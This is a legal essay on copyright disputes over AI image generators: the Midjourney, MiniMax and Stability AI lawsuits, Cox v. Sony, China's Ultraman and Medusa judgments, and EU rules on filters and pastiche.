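Midjourney filed its answer to Disney and Universal's lawsuit on 6 August 2025, according to Dexerto's *AI company Midjourney breaks silence on landmark Disney & Universal lawsuit*. It argued that training is fair use and resembles how people learn to draw, "not by memorizing individual artworks" but by absorbing patterns and techniques through practice (quoted in Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps*, 2025). Midjourney also denies that its model contains copies of the works, according to the law firm Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown*. It says that the model learns statistical relationships, and that training serves a different purpose from the originals and doesn't replace them.

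Midjourney could be right that training is lawful and still lose over the images it generates. A person may study *The Simpsons* for years without infringing copyright, but may not then sell drawings of Bart. The patterns a model learns from images of a famous character include the character's whole design, which Sag called the Snoopy problem.

Midjourney also argues that if anyone infringes, it is the subscriber who requests the picture. Randall McCarthy, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, similarly argues that users may alter a picture before they do anything with it, and that no one has ever been found guilty of infringement "before you're done painting". This helps a user who turns a rough Midjourney figure into something new, but it helps Midjourney less, because the finished, downloadable picture of Shrek it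 delivers is already a copy of the character, even if the user later changes it.

Bloomberg Government also reports that the studios may have to litigate each picture separately, because the pictures vary and fair use depends on context. That would be difficult with millions of pictures. Copyright in characters makes it somewhat easier, because the studios can point to the same ears and leather vest in every picture of Shrek.

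Midjourney argues that the studios use AI themselves. It says that dozens of its subscribers have Disney or Universal email addresses, and that Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, has called AI "an invaluable tool for artists". According to Videomaker's *Midjourney responds to Disney and Universal’s AI copyright lawsuit*, the company told the court that the studios "cannot have it both ways" by profiting from standard training practices while suing over them.

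This argument may have some force against the claim about training, but it is weaker against the claim about pictures. Disney has presumably agreed to it when its staff draw Darth Vader with Midjourney for work, but other subscribers don't have Disney's permission.

### The dispute over evidence

The court later combined Warner's lawsuit with Disney and Universal's. In June 2026 a magistrate judge, Joel Richlin, decided how much the studios had to reveal about their use of AI. Shumaker explains that the ruling required much less than the near-total disclosure some headlines suggested. Richlin allowed questions about market harm, technical safeguards and the scope of the order the studios want, but rejected most of Midjourney's other requests. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that he found them irrelevant or legally privileged.

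The evidence about safeguards could help either side. If the studios' staff use AI tools that reliably block other companies' characters, the studios can show that such filters are practical. If those tools miss many characters, the studios will find it harder to demand a nearly perfect filter from Midjourney.

Midjourney asked for a review of the ruling on 29 June. It argued that the studios' own training on other people's works would be "powerful evidence" that their industry considers such training fair use (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). Midjourney also accused the studios of "unclean hands", a doctrine that lets a court refuse to help a party that has itself behaved wrongly. Shumaker cautions that the doctrine requires misconduct directly related to the claims, so similar behaviour elsewhere in the industry isn't enough. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, has called Midjourney's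 efforts a "fishing expedition".

Midjourney has to reveal far more about its training. On 29 September, Richlin approved an agreement that requires the company to copy all the pictures and videos used to train its video generator and versions 4 to 8 of its image generator into storage that the studios' lawyers control. The data must include captions, and a named person must swear that nothing has been left out, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

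The captions may be especially revealing, because image generators learn from them which name belongs to which character. The studios accuse Midjourney of selecting their works for copying, but they also quote its founder, David Holz, as saying the company "grabs everything they can", which sounds more like indiscriminate collection. Captions showing that staff had sought out or carefully labelled film characters would support the studios' accusation.

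### What the *Cox* decision changed

In July 2026, Midjourney asked Judge Kronstadt to reject the contributory infringement claim, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony*. Cox, an internet provider, had received at least 163,148 infringement notices over two years and cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*.

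Justice Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, nevertheless rejected the contributory claim. According to Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony*, such a claim requires proof of intent, which copyright owners can establish only by showing that the defendant induced infringement or provided a service tailored to it.

Both routes come from older cases. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders, because the recorders had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it held that the file-sharing company Grokster could be liable, partly because it had courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for illegal music downloads. Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn’t Enough* (2026) notes that the two routes resemble rules in the patent statute. Copyright law has no such statute on contributory infringement, so courts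 have had to develop the rules.

Justice Sotomayor would have kept a broader test of whether a company materially contributed to the infringement, according to the American Intellectual Property Law Association's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). That test would have suited the studios better. They wrote their complaints before the decision and based part of the contributory claim on the letters they had sent Midjourney and on its failure to take "simple measures" such as filters. After *Cox*, neither is enough without proof of intent.

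The studios will also struggle to show that Midjourney tailored its service to infringement, because people use it to make many lawful pictures, so their remaining theory is inducement. Midjourney argues that the studios have not alleged that it affirmatively encouraged infringement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios reply that Midjourney misreads *Cox* and that they may still sue a company for intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

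Their best evidence of promotion is probably the Explore page, which shows visitors pictures of the characters along with the prompts that produced them. A visitor who likes a picture of Deadpool can copy the prompt and make another. Midjourney could answer that the page displays whatever subscribers make, including many pictures that don't copy anyone's character, and that the company has never urged anyone to draw Deadpool. Kronstadt had not ruled on the motion by mid-October 2026. Even if Midjourney wins the motion, the direct and vicarious claims will remain.

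*Cox* matters most to AI companies whose users count as the ones making the copies. Suppose an illustrator writes to such a company to complain that its users keep making pictures of her cartoon hedgehog. Before *Cox*, if the company did nothing, the letter helped her prove contributory infringement. Now the company can ignore the letter with much less risk, provided it hasn't encouraged the copying. If the company itself counts as making the copies, however, the letter may help prove that later copies were wilful.

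### The order in the MiniMax case

On 26 May 2026, two months after *Cox*, Judge Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the studios' lawsuit against MiniMax. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* describes the defendants as one company in Shanghai and another in Singapore. The defendants had argued that American courts had no authority over them, that the studios hadn't adequately claimed copyright in the characters apart from the films, and that their theory of infringement was inadequate.

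MiniMax had applied to register its name as a US trade mark, and Blumenfeld held that the application was enough at this stage to give the court authority over the companies. He also found that the complaint identified dozens of characters distinctive enough for protection, citing *DC Comics v. Towle*, the Batmobile case.

The studios' evidence of copying included pictures and videos that their own lawyers had generated. Blumenfeld thought that these samples plausibly established that Hailuo AI "readily produces infringing images when prompted". That is a reasonable conclusion about what the system can do, but the samples don't show that any ordinary user has infringed, because a lawyer who types "Darth Vader" to collect evidence is acting for the copyright owner.

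That gap can matter to a secondary claim, which requires a direct infringement by someone else. In March 2025 a court dismissed music publishers' secondary claims against Anthropic because they had not identified such an infringement, but let them amend their complaint. The Center for Art Law suggests that Midjourney's Explore page may fill this gap for the studios, since it displays pictures that subscribers requested.

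Blumenfeld held that the studios' allegations about MiniMax's advertising were enough for a contributory infringement claim based on inducement. The studios alleged that MiniMax called Hailuo AI a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and advertised it on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram with AI-made pictures and videos of their superheroes. They also alleged that it paid Instagram users to promote the service with the characters.

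The MiniMax order shows that a contributory claim against an AI company can survive *Cox*, at least at the start of a case. The studios' contributory claim against Midjourney is weaker, because MiniMax allegedly chose superheroes for its advertisements and paid people to spread them, while Midjourney's Explore page mostly displays what subscribers have made. Kronstadt is also free to disagree with Blumenfeld, because one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind another.

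Blumenfeld let both the direct and the secondary claims proceed, which leaves open whether MiniMax or its users make the copies. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and considers whether they plausibly amount to a violation. Blumenfeld therefore did not decide whether MiniMax had trained on the studios' films, whether its pictures infringed their copyrights, or whether it has a fair use defence.

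### Who makes the copy

Courts have long had to decide who makes a copy when a customer uses a company's machine. A customer who copies a book on a shop's photocopier makes the copy, but the shop makes it if an employee copies the book at the customer's request. In 2008 the Second Circuit used this distinction in a case about Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record television programmes on its own computers. The court held that the customers made the copies because they chose the programme and gave the command, which the machine carried out automatically. Cartoon Network, one of the channels that lost the case, is now among the companies suing Midjourney.

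Midjourney wants a court to treat its image generator like a recorder. Both respond automatically, and no Midjourney employee reads the prompt. However, a recorder only copies the programme a customer selects, while an image generator adds details of its own. If someone types only "Sonic", it adds the quills, gloves and shoes. Disney and Universal make the same point about their characters, noting that the pictures often contain costumes, backgrounds and accessories that weren't in the prompt.

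The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the court in the Midjourney case, held in *VHT v. Zillow* (2019) that a company infringes directly only if it does more than run its system, for example by selecting the material or instigating the copying. Zillow, a property website, let users save photographs of houses to boards of home-improvement ideas. It was not directly liable for photographs that users had chosen, but it was liable for displaying the ones its own staff had selected and tagged for a searchable collection.

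Under that rule, the Explore page could make Midjourney directly liable for displaying characters, even if its subscribers made the pictures. The studios allege that Midjourney curates the page, but they will need to prove that its staff or a system following its instructions chooses what visitors see.

Who is responsible for the pictures themselves may depend on the prompt. A subscriber who uploads a still from *Shrek* and asks for the same ogre in a hat has chosen both the character and the image to work from. One who types "Shrek" has chosen the character but left the drawing to Midjourney, so a court could reasonably hold both of them responsible. A subscriber who types "Superhero fight scene" and gets Spider-Man did not choose the character and is hard to regard as the sole author of the copy, which is why prompts without names are so useful to the studios.

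A filter could strengthen the company's argument that the user is responsible. Suppose a generator blocks the name "Sonic" and screens its images for the character, but a user spends an hour describing quills and shoes until a version gets through. That user has done much more to bring about the copy, and the company has tried to prevent it. A filter that blocks only names would help the company less, because people could still get Sonic by accident.

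Filters can also count against a company, because they show that it can supervise its users, and that ability is part of the test for vicarious liability. This is a poor reason to go without character filters, though, since Midjourney's nudity filter already suggests that the company can supervise its users.

An assistant that reads each request and decides whether to draw the character is harder to compare to a photocopier. If Claude recognizes Sonic in a request and draws him anyway, it has acted much like an employee behind the counter at a copy shop. Anthropic could still argue that the user gave the order and that software can't make a choice in the legal sense. But companies that advertise how well their models understand requests may have trouble persuading a judge that they only follow commands.

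## The Ultraman judgments and the legal duty to filter

In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) decided that an AI company, rather than its user, made the copy when its system drew Ultraman, and ordered the company to prevent further copies. Ultraman is a silver giant with egg-shaped eyes who has fought monsters on Japanese television since 1966. The judgment may be the first anywhere to hold the operator of a generative AI service directly liable for copyright infringement. American courts have yet to decide whether the company or the user makes the copy when a system draws a protected character.

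### Ten pictures of Ultraman

The defendant ran a website, called Tab in the judgment, with a chatbot and an image generator for paying members. According to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024), the generator used another company's model through an API. SCLA, which holds the Chinese licence for Ultraman, found in late December 2023 that Tab generated images of him on request. It sued, and won about five weeks later.

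SCLA used short prompts. "Generate Ultraman" produced Ultraman, and further prompts produced versions with long hair or in the style of an illustration. *生成AI による著作権侵害の一考察* (呉, 2025) describes how the court listed seven features of Ultraman Tiga, one version of the hero, and compared ten of Tab's pictures with him.

| Pictures | What they kept | What they changed | Right infringed |
|---|---|---|---|
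| 1–3 | Silver body with coloured lines; egg-shaped eyes on either side of a central line; V-shaped chest armour | Very little | Reproduction |
| 4–6 | V-shaped chest armour, a crystal on the chest and red lines down the sides | Drawn as illustrations | Adaptation |
| 7–10 | Typical elements of Ultraman | Merged with somebody else's cartoon character | Adaptation |

The last seven pictures were still unlawful despite their changes. The court found that they kept part of Ultraman's original expression and added new features, which made them adaptations. An American court would probably have called them derivative works.

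呉, a doctoral student at Nihon University in Japan, thinks a court should examine the prompt instead of the picture, so that a picture resembling Ultraman does not infringe if the user described it in their own words. The court was right to compare the pictures, because 呉's test would excuse every copy that a user obtains by indirect anchoring. 呉 also overlooks how little of the drawing comes from the prompt, since even a user who types "Ultraman" hasn't described his stripes or his chest armour.

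呉 raises a better objection about access. A Chinese court has to find that the defendant could have encountered the original, and this court presumed so because anyone in China can watch Ultraman on the main streaming sites. But Tab's owner had not trained the model, so it is unclear whose access should count. The answer makes no difference for Ultraman, but it could decide a case about an obscure character. A website's owner has probably never heard of an illustrator with a few hundred readers, but the model's developer may have trained it on her drawings.

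Tab's owner argued that the other company was responsible for the pictures. The law firm KWM's *China’s First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* explains that the court rejected this because China's 2023 rules for generative AI services cover anyone who offers such a service to users, including through another company's API. By the same reasoning, a shop that uses another company's image model to make party banners is responsible for the images it produces.

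SCLA asked for 300,000 yuan and got 10,000, or about $1,400. The court held that Tab's owner was at fault because it had no channel for complaints, gave users no warning about other people's rights and did not label its pictures as AI-made. These failures mattered because a Chinese court considers fault when it awards damages. Fixing them would not have prevented the pictures, except perhaps by discouraging a few users.

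### What a keyword filter satisfies

Tab's owner blocked the word "Ultraman" as soon as it received the court papers, but at the trial users could still get a picture of him by typing "Tiga", according to Wolters Kluwer's *Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* The court gave the company some credit for the filter when it set the damages. According to KWM, it also ordered the company to stop the generator from producing any picture substantially similar to the Ultraman works when users enter prompts related to Ultraman.

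The court refused to order Tab's owner to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the company had not trained the model. For the same reason, the company could hardly retrain it, so filters were its main way to comply.

A keyword filter can satisfy part of such an order. The company can block "Tiga", "Dyna" and the names of the other Ultramen, and the licensee could supply the full list. The filter would also block a few lawful requests. *Tiga* is the Indonesian and Malay word for "three", so a multilingual service that blocked it would refuse a request in either language for a picture of three cats.

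The filter fails when a user asks for a silver giant with egg-shaped eyes, red and blue stripes and V-shaped chest armour, because the prompt includes none of the names. It does include several of the features that the court listed, so it would be odd to call it unrelated to Ultraman. A shorter prompt, such as "giant silver hero from space", is harder to classify, and Tab could honestly say that it had no reason to think of Ultraman. He and colleagues found that descriptions without a name produce many of the same characters as the names do. To comply in these cases, Tab would have to compare each finished picture with reference pictures of the Ultramen, which SCLA could also supply.

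Read literally, the order also requires a perfect result, which no published filter has achieved. Yet the same court wrote that it is "unwise to overburden service providers" while the industry is young, and asked only for "reasonable and affordable precautions". These positions are hard to reconcile, because if one Ultraman in a thousand attempts still got through, Tab would have taken reasonable precautions and still broken the order. The NYS Science & Technology Law Center points out that US courts have had similar trouble deciding how much filtering to require of sites such as YouTube and what triggers the duty.

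### Ultraman models made by users

SCLA's next case concerned a platform where users made their own Ultraman models. They used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a cheap way to teach an existing image generator something new. The generator stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers. LoRA leaves each grid $W$ alone and trains two narrow grids, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

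$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while a $B$ with 8 columns and an $A$ with 8 rows contain 16,000 in total. A user can therefore train an add-on from a small set of pictures and share it as a small file. Anyone who combines it with the original generator can draw the character consistently.

A user of this platform had uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chosen a base model, trained an add-on and published it. Other users could then apply the add-on to their own prompts. The platform recommended Ultraman pictures and models on its homepage and listed them under "IP Works". The platform argued that it only provided a neutral tool and that users supplied every picture of Ultraman.

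The Hangzhou Internet Court agreed in September 2024 that the platform had not copied Ultraman itself. It also held that a platform has no general duty to check what users upload or generate in advance. But it found the platform liable for helping its users infringe, because it should have known what they were doing and had not taken reasonable care. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* sets out the court's reasons:

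- The platform had adapted open-source models for its own service and earned membership fees from it. It also rewarded users for publishing models.
- Ultraman is famous, and the infringing pictures were visible on the homepage and on the covers of the models.
- Ordinary image generators give unpredictable results, but an Ultraman add-on draws Ultraman reliably, so the platform could foresee the outcome and intervene.
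- The platform began blocking Ultraman only after SCLA sued, which proved that it could have done so earlier.

The third reason is the most useful for judging other systems. Although a company can't foresee every character a general image generator might produce, it can foresee what a model called "Ultraman" will draw. The judgment may be harder to apply to an add-on called "silver hero" with a landscape on its cover. That add-on might draw Ultraman just as reliably, but the platform would have much less reason to notice.

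The court was stricter than American courts were in *Cox*. It treated membership fees as direct profit from the infringement, and held the platform liable for infringement it should have known about, without requiring intent.

The court ordered the platform to pay 30,000 yuan and to delete only the pictures and models that directly infringed SCLA's rights. SCLA had asked for more, including a platform-wide block on the character and its keywords, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*.

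SCLA appealed and argued that the platform had also competed unfairly. As part of this claim it listed 18 pictures and models that Hogan Lovells describes as "somewhat specious", apparently meaning they resembled Ultraman only loosely. The appeals court rejected the claim in December 2024. It held that a complaint based on copyright in Ultraman belongs under copyright law, and that courts should not judge the same conduct again under unfair competition law. An owner who loses a copyright claim because a variant is too different may therefore find it hard to win on unfair competition instead.

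### The Medusa case

In November 2025, a court in Shanghai's Jinshan district decided a similar case about Medusa, a character in the Chinese animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. A user named Li had trained a Medusa add-on and shared it along with pictures and short videos. The court ordered Li to pay 50,000 yuan, according to the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025), but cleared the platform.

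The platform had taken most of the steps that the Hangzhou platform had neglected. It warned users about copyright, had a complaints and review process, promptly removed the Medusa models after the owner complained, and updated its screening. MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) reports that a higher court has since upheld the ruling.

| | Guangzhou | Hangzhou | Shanghai |
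|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Ultraman | Ultraman | Medusa |
| Who taught the model the character | An outside developer | A user | A user |
| Who was liable | The company, for its own copying | The platform, for helping users | Only the user |
| What the company had done | Blocked one name, after the lawsuit | Promoted the models, then blocked them after the lawsuit | Warned users, screened models and removed them on request |
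| Damages in yuan | 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |

The Shanghai court disagreed with the Guangzhou court about adaptation. According to the case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, it held that Li had not adapted Medusa, because an adaptation is a new creative work and Li had contributed too little creativity to make one. On this reasoning, a user who types "Ultraman with long hair" hasn't adapted Ultraman either. The owner could still claim that the picture reproduces part of the character, but that claim weakens as the picture differs more from the original.

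In *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, the lawyers Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) try to draw a common rule from the three judgments. They conclude that platforms need not check users' prompts or training pictures beforehand, but must take reasonable care, which can include blocking prompts and filtering keywords. They expect more care from companies that profit from the service. They also say a platform doesn't infringe directly when users upload the pictures and write the prompts. This fits the Hangzhou and Shanghai cases but not the Guangzhou case, where users uploaded nothing and the company was directly liable.

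In November 2026 Tang Ruoyu, a judge at the Jinshan court, said that AI platforms can rely on the "notice and delete" rule in China's Civil Code. A platform that promptly removes or blocks infringing material after the owner complains does not have to pay damages, according to the Shanghai news outlet 上观新闻's *AI侵权怎么判？* (2026). This works well for a site that hosts a Medusa model, because the site can delete the model, but less well for an image generator that learned Medusa in training, because the next user can make another picture in seconds. A complaint about a generator can only have a lasting effect if the company starts to filter.

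China's Supreme People's Court issued its first guidelines on AI disputes in September 2026. The 24 articles cover issues ranging from deepfakes to self-driving car accidents, according to *China’s Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). ChinaTechNews' account mentions no standard for filtering characters.

### A reason to filter in America and a promise in Europe

American law gives AI companies a reason to filter but doesn't require it. In the pre-publication version of its report on AI training, released in May 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office discusses safeguards mainly under the third factor of fair use, the amount taken. Developers of image generators usually copy whole pictures, which counts against fair use. But courts have also considered how much of a work reaches the public. Google copied millions of entire books for its search engine and still won,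 partly because it showed readers only short extracts. The Office thinks effective safeguards, including output filters, can help AI developers in the same way.

The Office also gives the example of a developer who further trains an image model on a popular animated series so that it can draw the characters. The Office finds it hard to see such a use as transformative unless the developer is targeting the series for comment or parody. The Ultraman add-ons match this example quite closely. The Hangzhou court was more lenient about training and applied its stricter standard to the output.

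The report does not bind judges, but one soon reasoned similarly. In June 2025, Judge Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on lawfully bought books was fair use. He noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to block infringing text, and that the authors had not complained of any such text. He wrote that the case would have been different if they had.

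In Europe, companies can promise to filter by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its copyright chapter has five measures. Three deal with having a copyright policy and collecting training data from the web, and one requires a contact point where owners can complain. The remaining one concerns output and has two commitments:

1. The company will use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent its model from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way.
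2. It will forbid infringing uses in its terms. If it releases the model under an open-source licence, it will warn users in the documentation instead.

These apply whether the company runs the model itself or supplies it to others. The developer of Tab's generator was not held liable in the Guangzhou case because SCLA had not sued it, but a developer that signs the code takes on part of the filtering.

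The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Signing the code is one way to show that they have one, and a company that doesn't sign has to show it by other means. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the code itself. Following the code is also no defence if a rights owner sues for infringement.

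Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Midjourney and MiniMax, which Hollywood studios were suing or about to sue over the use of characters, were not on the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025.

The code's wording is also looser than the Guangzhou order's. "Appropriate and proportionate" leaves room for a filter to miss some characters, and the code sets no figure for how many. A company could probably defend a filter that missed an obscure character, but could hardly defend one that missed Sonic whenever a user left out his name.

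### Pastiche as a limit on filters

European copyright law lets people use protected works for caricature, parody and pastiche without permission. Parody was fairly well defined, but it was unclear what counted as pastiche until the EU's Court of Justice decided *Pelham* on 14 April 2026. The dispute began in the 1990s, when the producer Moses Pelham looped about two seconds of a track by the German band Kraftwerk under a new song.

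The law firm Simkins summarizes the Court's two-part test in *Kraftwerk revisited* (2026). A pastiche must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and it must use characteristic elements of that work in a recognizable artistic or creative dialogue with it. *Use as pastiche of another person's work or rendition protected by copyright* (García Vidal, 2026) points out that the dialogue doesn't need to be funny. The exception does not cover all creative reuse, and *Kraftwerk Case* (Szczepanski, 2026) adds that it does not cover plagiarism.

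A green hedgehog called Dash with Sonic's quills and shoes would probably fail this test. He may be noticeably different from Sonic, but a picture that passes him off as a new character isn't in recognizable dialogue with the original. A drawing of Sonic slumped at a bus stop has a better chance because it plays on his speed. Fan art could go either way. A woodblock print of Sonic as a weary samurai might count as a dialogue with the original, but a birthday banner showing him in his usual pose would not.

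The Court also decided that the test is objective. The artist's intention doesn't matter as long as someone who knows the original can recognize the pastiche, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *CJEU*. This makes the exception somewhat easier for an AI system to apply than American fair use, which depends partly on the purpose of the copying. A vision-language model can at least judge from the finished picture whether it comments on Sonic or merely shows him. It will still get many cases wrong, since judges and artists disagree about them too.

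The EU's 2001 copyright directive left the exception optional, but a 2019 directive made it mandatory for certain online uses, as Mondaq's *Second CJEU Ruling in the Pelham Case Defines the Notion of Pastiche* explains. Those uses are mainly uploads to sharing sites such as YouTube. In a 2022 case brought by Poland, the Court of Justice held that a sharing site's filter must be able to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads, because one that can't would threaten freedom of expression.

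That ruling was about sites that host what users upload, so it probably doesn't apply directly to an image generator. But a European court that ordered a company to filter Sonic would face the same concern, and would have trouble justifying an order as broad as the one in Guangzhou. A generator that could never draw anything substantially similar to Ultraman could not draw a pastiche of him. But the pastiche exception doesn't help a cartoonist whom Claude refuses, because it protects people from being sued and doesn't oblige a company to draw for them.

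### Should the law require filters?

The best argument for a legal duty to filter is that owners can't see most of the copies. A studio can search YouTube for its characters and report what it finds, but it can't search the pictures that people make in private conversations with an assistant. A rule that relies on complaints about individual pictures therefore misses most of the copies. The company that runs the system can check every picture before delivering it.

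Competition is another reason, because refusals annoy customers and a company that filters well may lose them to one that doesn't. According to Warner, Midjourney promised its subscribers "fewer blocked jobs" when it loosened its filter. A duty that applied to every company would remove the advantage of filtering less, at least among companies subject to the same courts.

Opponents reply that a duty to filter would give companies more reason to refuse lawful requests, such as parodies. A legislator could counter this by giving users a right to complain about wrongful refusals, as the EU did for people whose uploads a sharing site blocks. That right would help only users who can wait for a complaint to be resolved, so it wouldn't help a parent who needs a banner within days.

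The number of characters matters as well. Suppose a filter compares each new picture with $N$ protected characters, and an innocent picture has a chance $f$ of wrongly matching any one of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that the filter blocks an innocent picture is:

$$P(\text{wrongly blocked}) = 1-(1-f)^N$$

With an invented error rate of one in a million, the results are:

| Characters in the filter | Innocent pictures blocked |
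|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

Real errors aren't independent. A picture of a teapot will match almost nothing, while a picture of a cartoon mouse may match dozens of characters. The company could also require a closer match before it blocks a picture, but it would then miss more disguised variants. Still, the figures show why a duty to block characters that owners have reported is much more practical than a duty to block every character that anyone owns.

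That kind of duty would also suit small owners fairly well. The illustrator could send in a few drawings of her hedgehog, and the company would then have to watch for him. Somebody would have to check the claims, though, because people could register characters they don't own, and Disney could submit the 1928 Mickey Mouse, whose US copyright has expired, along with the later versions.

Cost is a weaker objection than it used to be. Taniguchi and colleagues' filter reached a decision in less than half a second on one image generator. A start-up might still struggle to collect and maintain the reference pictures, and a duty to filter could favour companies such as Google and OpenAI, which can spread the expense over many more users. Rights owners could reduce this problem by sharing one collection that every company may use.

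Such a duty would not restrain people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, since they can remove the filter. The law can still apply to them when they publish or sell what they make, as it did to Li in Shanghai.

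## Artworks, styles and logos: two lawsuits against Stability AI

Anyone can download Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, and run it without the company's filters. Two lawsuits against the company concern artworks and logos more than characters. In California, a group of artists say that Stable Diffusion copies their pictures and imitates their styles. The law treats copying a picture very differently from imitating a style. In London, the photo agency Getty Images complained that the generator put Getty's watermark on pictures it had nothing to do with.

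### What the artists claim

In January 2023, three artists, including the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, a website where artists show their work. Their complaint covered both training and pictures that the systems generated "in the style" of the artists, according to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*. Seven more artists joined later, including the fantasy painter Grzegorz Rutkowski. The plaintiffs also added a fourth defendant, Runway, which they say helped train Stable Diffusion.

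In October 2023, Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed every claim except the one that Stability had copied pictures for training, but he let the artists amend their complaint. His ruling on the amended complaint, *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), was much more favorable to them.

| Claim | Against | Ruling in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
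| Copying pictures for training | Stability, Runway, Midjourney | Goes ahead |
| Using or distributing a model that itself contains copies | Runway, DeviantArt | Goes ahead |
| Inducing other people to infringe | Stability, Runway | Goes ahead |
| Removing signatures and other copyright information | Stability, Runway, Midjourney | Dismissed for good |
| Profiting unfairly from the artists' works | All four | Dismissed, with one last chance to amend |
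| Suggesting that the artists endorse the product | Midjourney | Goes ahead |
| Imitating the look that identifies each artist's work | Midjourney | Goes ahead |

As in the MiniMax case, these were rulings on motions to dismiss, so Judge Orrick decided only that the surviving claims were plausible.

The claim about signatures failed because the artists had not pointed to any generated picture identical to one of theirs. Judge Orrick called the law unsettled but agreed with another California judge that the statute requires an identical copy. In his court, this claim would therefore not cover a disguised variant, though the variant may still infringe copyright.

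The inducement claims predate *Cox v. Sony* and may be harder to prove now. Judge Orrick thought it plausible that Stability had designed Stable Diffusion to facilitate infringement. If the artists can prove that, they may satisfy the *Cox* test of a service tailored to infringement. The claim against Runway looks weaker because it rests largely on Runway's knowledge and its distribution of the model.

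The case is still far from a trial. In September 2026, Judge Orrick postponed the hearing on the main legal questions to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). It was the second delay of about three months that year, and he wrote that he did not expect to grant another. He will also consider at that hearing whether the ten artists may sue on behalf of everyone in the United States who owns copyright in a picture used for training.

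### Copying a picture and imitating a style

US copyright does not protect styles, because a style is a way of making pictures and the copyright statute excludes ideas, processes and methods. Picasso could own the copyright in a Cubist portrait of three women, but other painters could paint three women in a Cubist style as long as they didn't copy his portrait.

A dispute over a film poster shows where imitating a style becomes copying. In 1976, Saul Steinberg drew a cover for *The New Yorker* that showed a few Manhattan blocks in detail, with the rest of the world tiny behind them. Columbia Pictures later advertised the film *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster that faced the opposite direction, over similar blocks towards Moscow. Steinberg sued, and in 1987 a federal court in New York ruled in his favour. Columbia was free to make fun of New Yorkers' narrow view of the world, but its poster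 used the same view down a wide cross street and many of the same buildings, even the water towers. The judge counted the similar style as further evidence of copying, so imitating a style can strengthen the case against someone who has also copied the details.

By the same reasoning, a user may ask an image generator to draw Leeds as a self-important resident sees it, in thin, sketchy lines, because the request uses Steinberg's idea and style but none of the buildings he drew.

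AI companies rely on this distinction in court. In a newer lawsuit over about 104,000 car photographs, Stability, Runway and DeviantArt argued in October 2026 that their outputs copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). The argument fits photographs of cars on plain backgrounds fairly well, because the manufacturer designed the car and many photographers use the same angles and lighting, leaving little for one photographer to own.

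The artists have tried to protect their styles through trade mark law instead. Midjourney's chief executive posted a list of 4,700 artists on the chat platform Discord and promoted it as a guide to the styles the system could produce. Five of the artists suing were on the list. They argue that it misleads people into thinking they endorse Midjourney, and that each of them has a distinctive "trade dress", which usually means packaging or a product design by which buyers recognise the maker, such as the shape of a famous soft-drink bottle.

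Judge Orrick let the trade dress and endorsement claims go ahead, but the trade dress claim is unlikely to succeed. He agreed that nobody can own "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings", and acknowledged a leading treatise's view that courts have "almost uniformly" refused to treat an artist's style as a trade mark. The claim survived because the artists had listed combinations of recurring elements and because Midjourney had used their names. The endorsement claim is more promising because it would only stop a company from using Rutkowski's name to sell its product, leaving everyone free to paint like him.

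### How a request for a style can produce a copy

An image generator learns whatever the pictures captioned with an artist's name have in common, and doesn't store her style separately from them. If 1,000 training pictures carry her name and show 1,000 different paintings, they probably share a palette, a kind of brushwork and some favourite subjects, and a request for her style will produce a new picture with those traits. But if 900 of them are reproductions of one popular poster, they mostly share the poster's design, and a request for her style may produce something close to it. An artist with one big hit is therefore probably more likely to be copied than one with a large and varied body of work.

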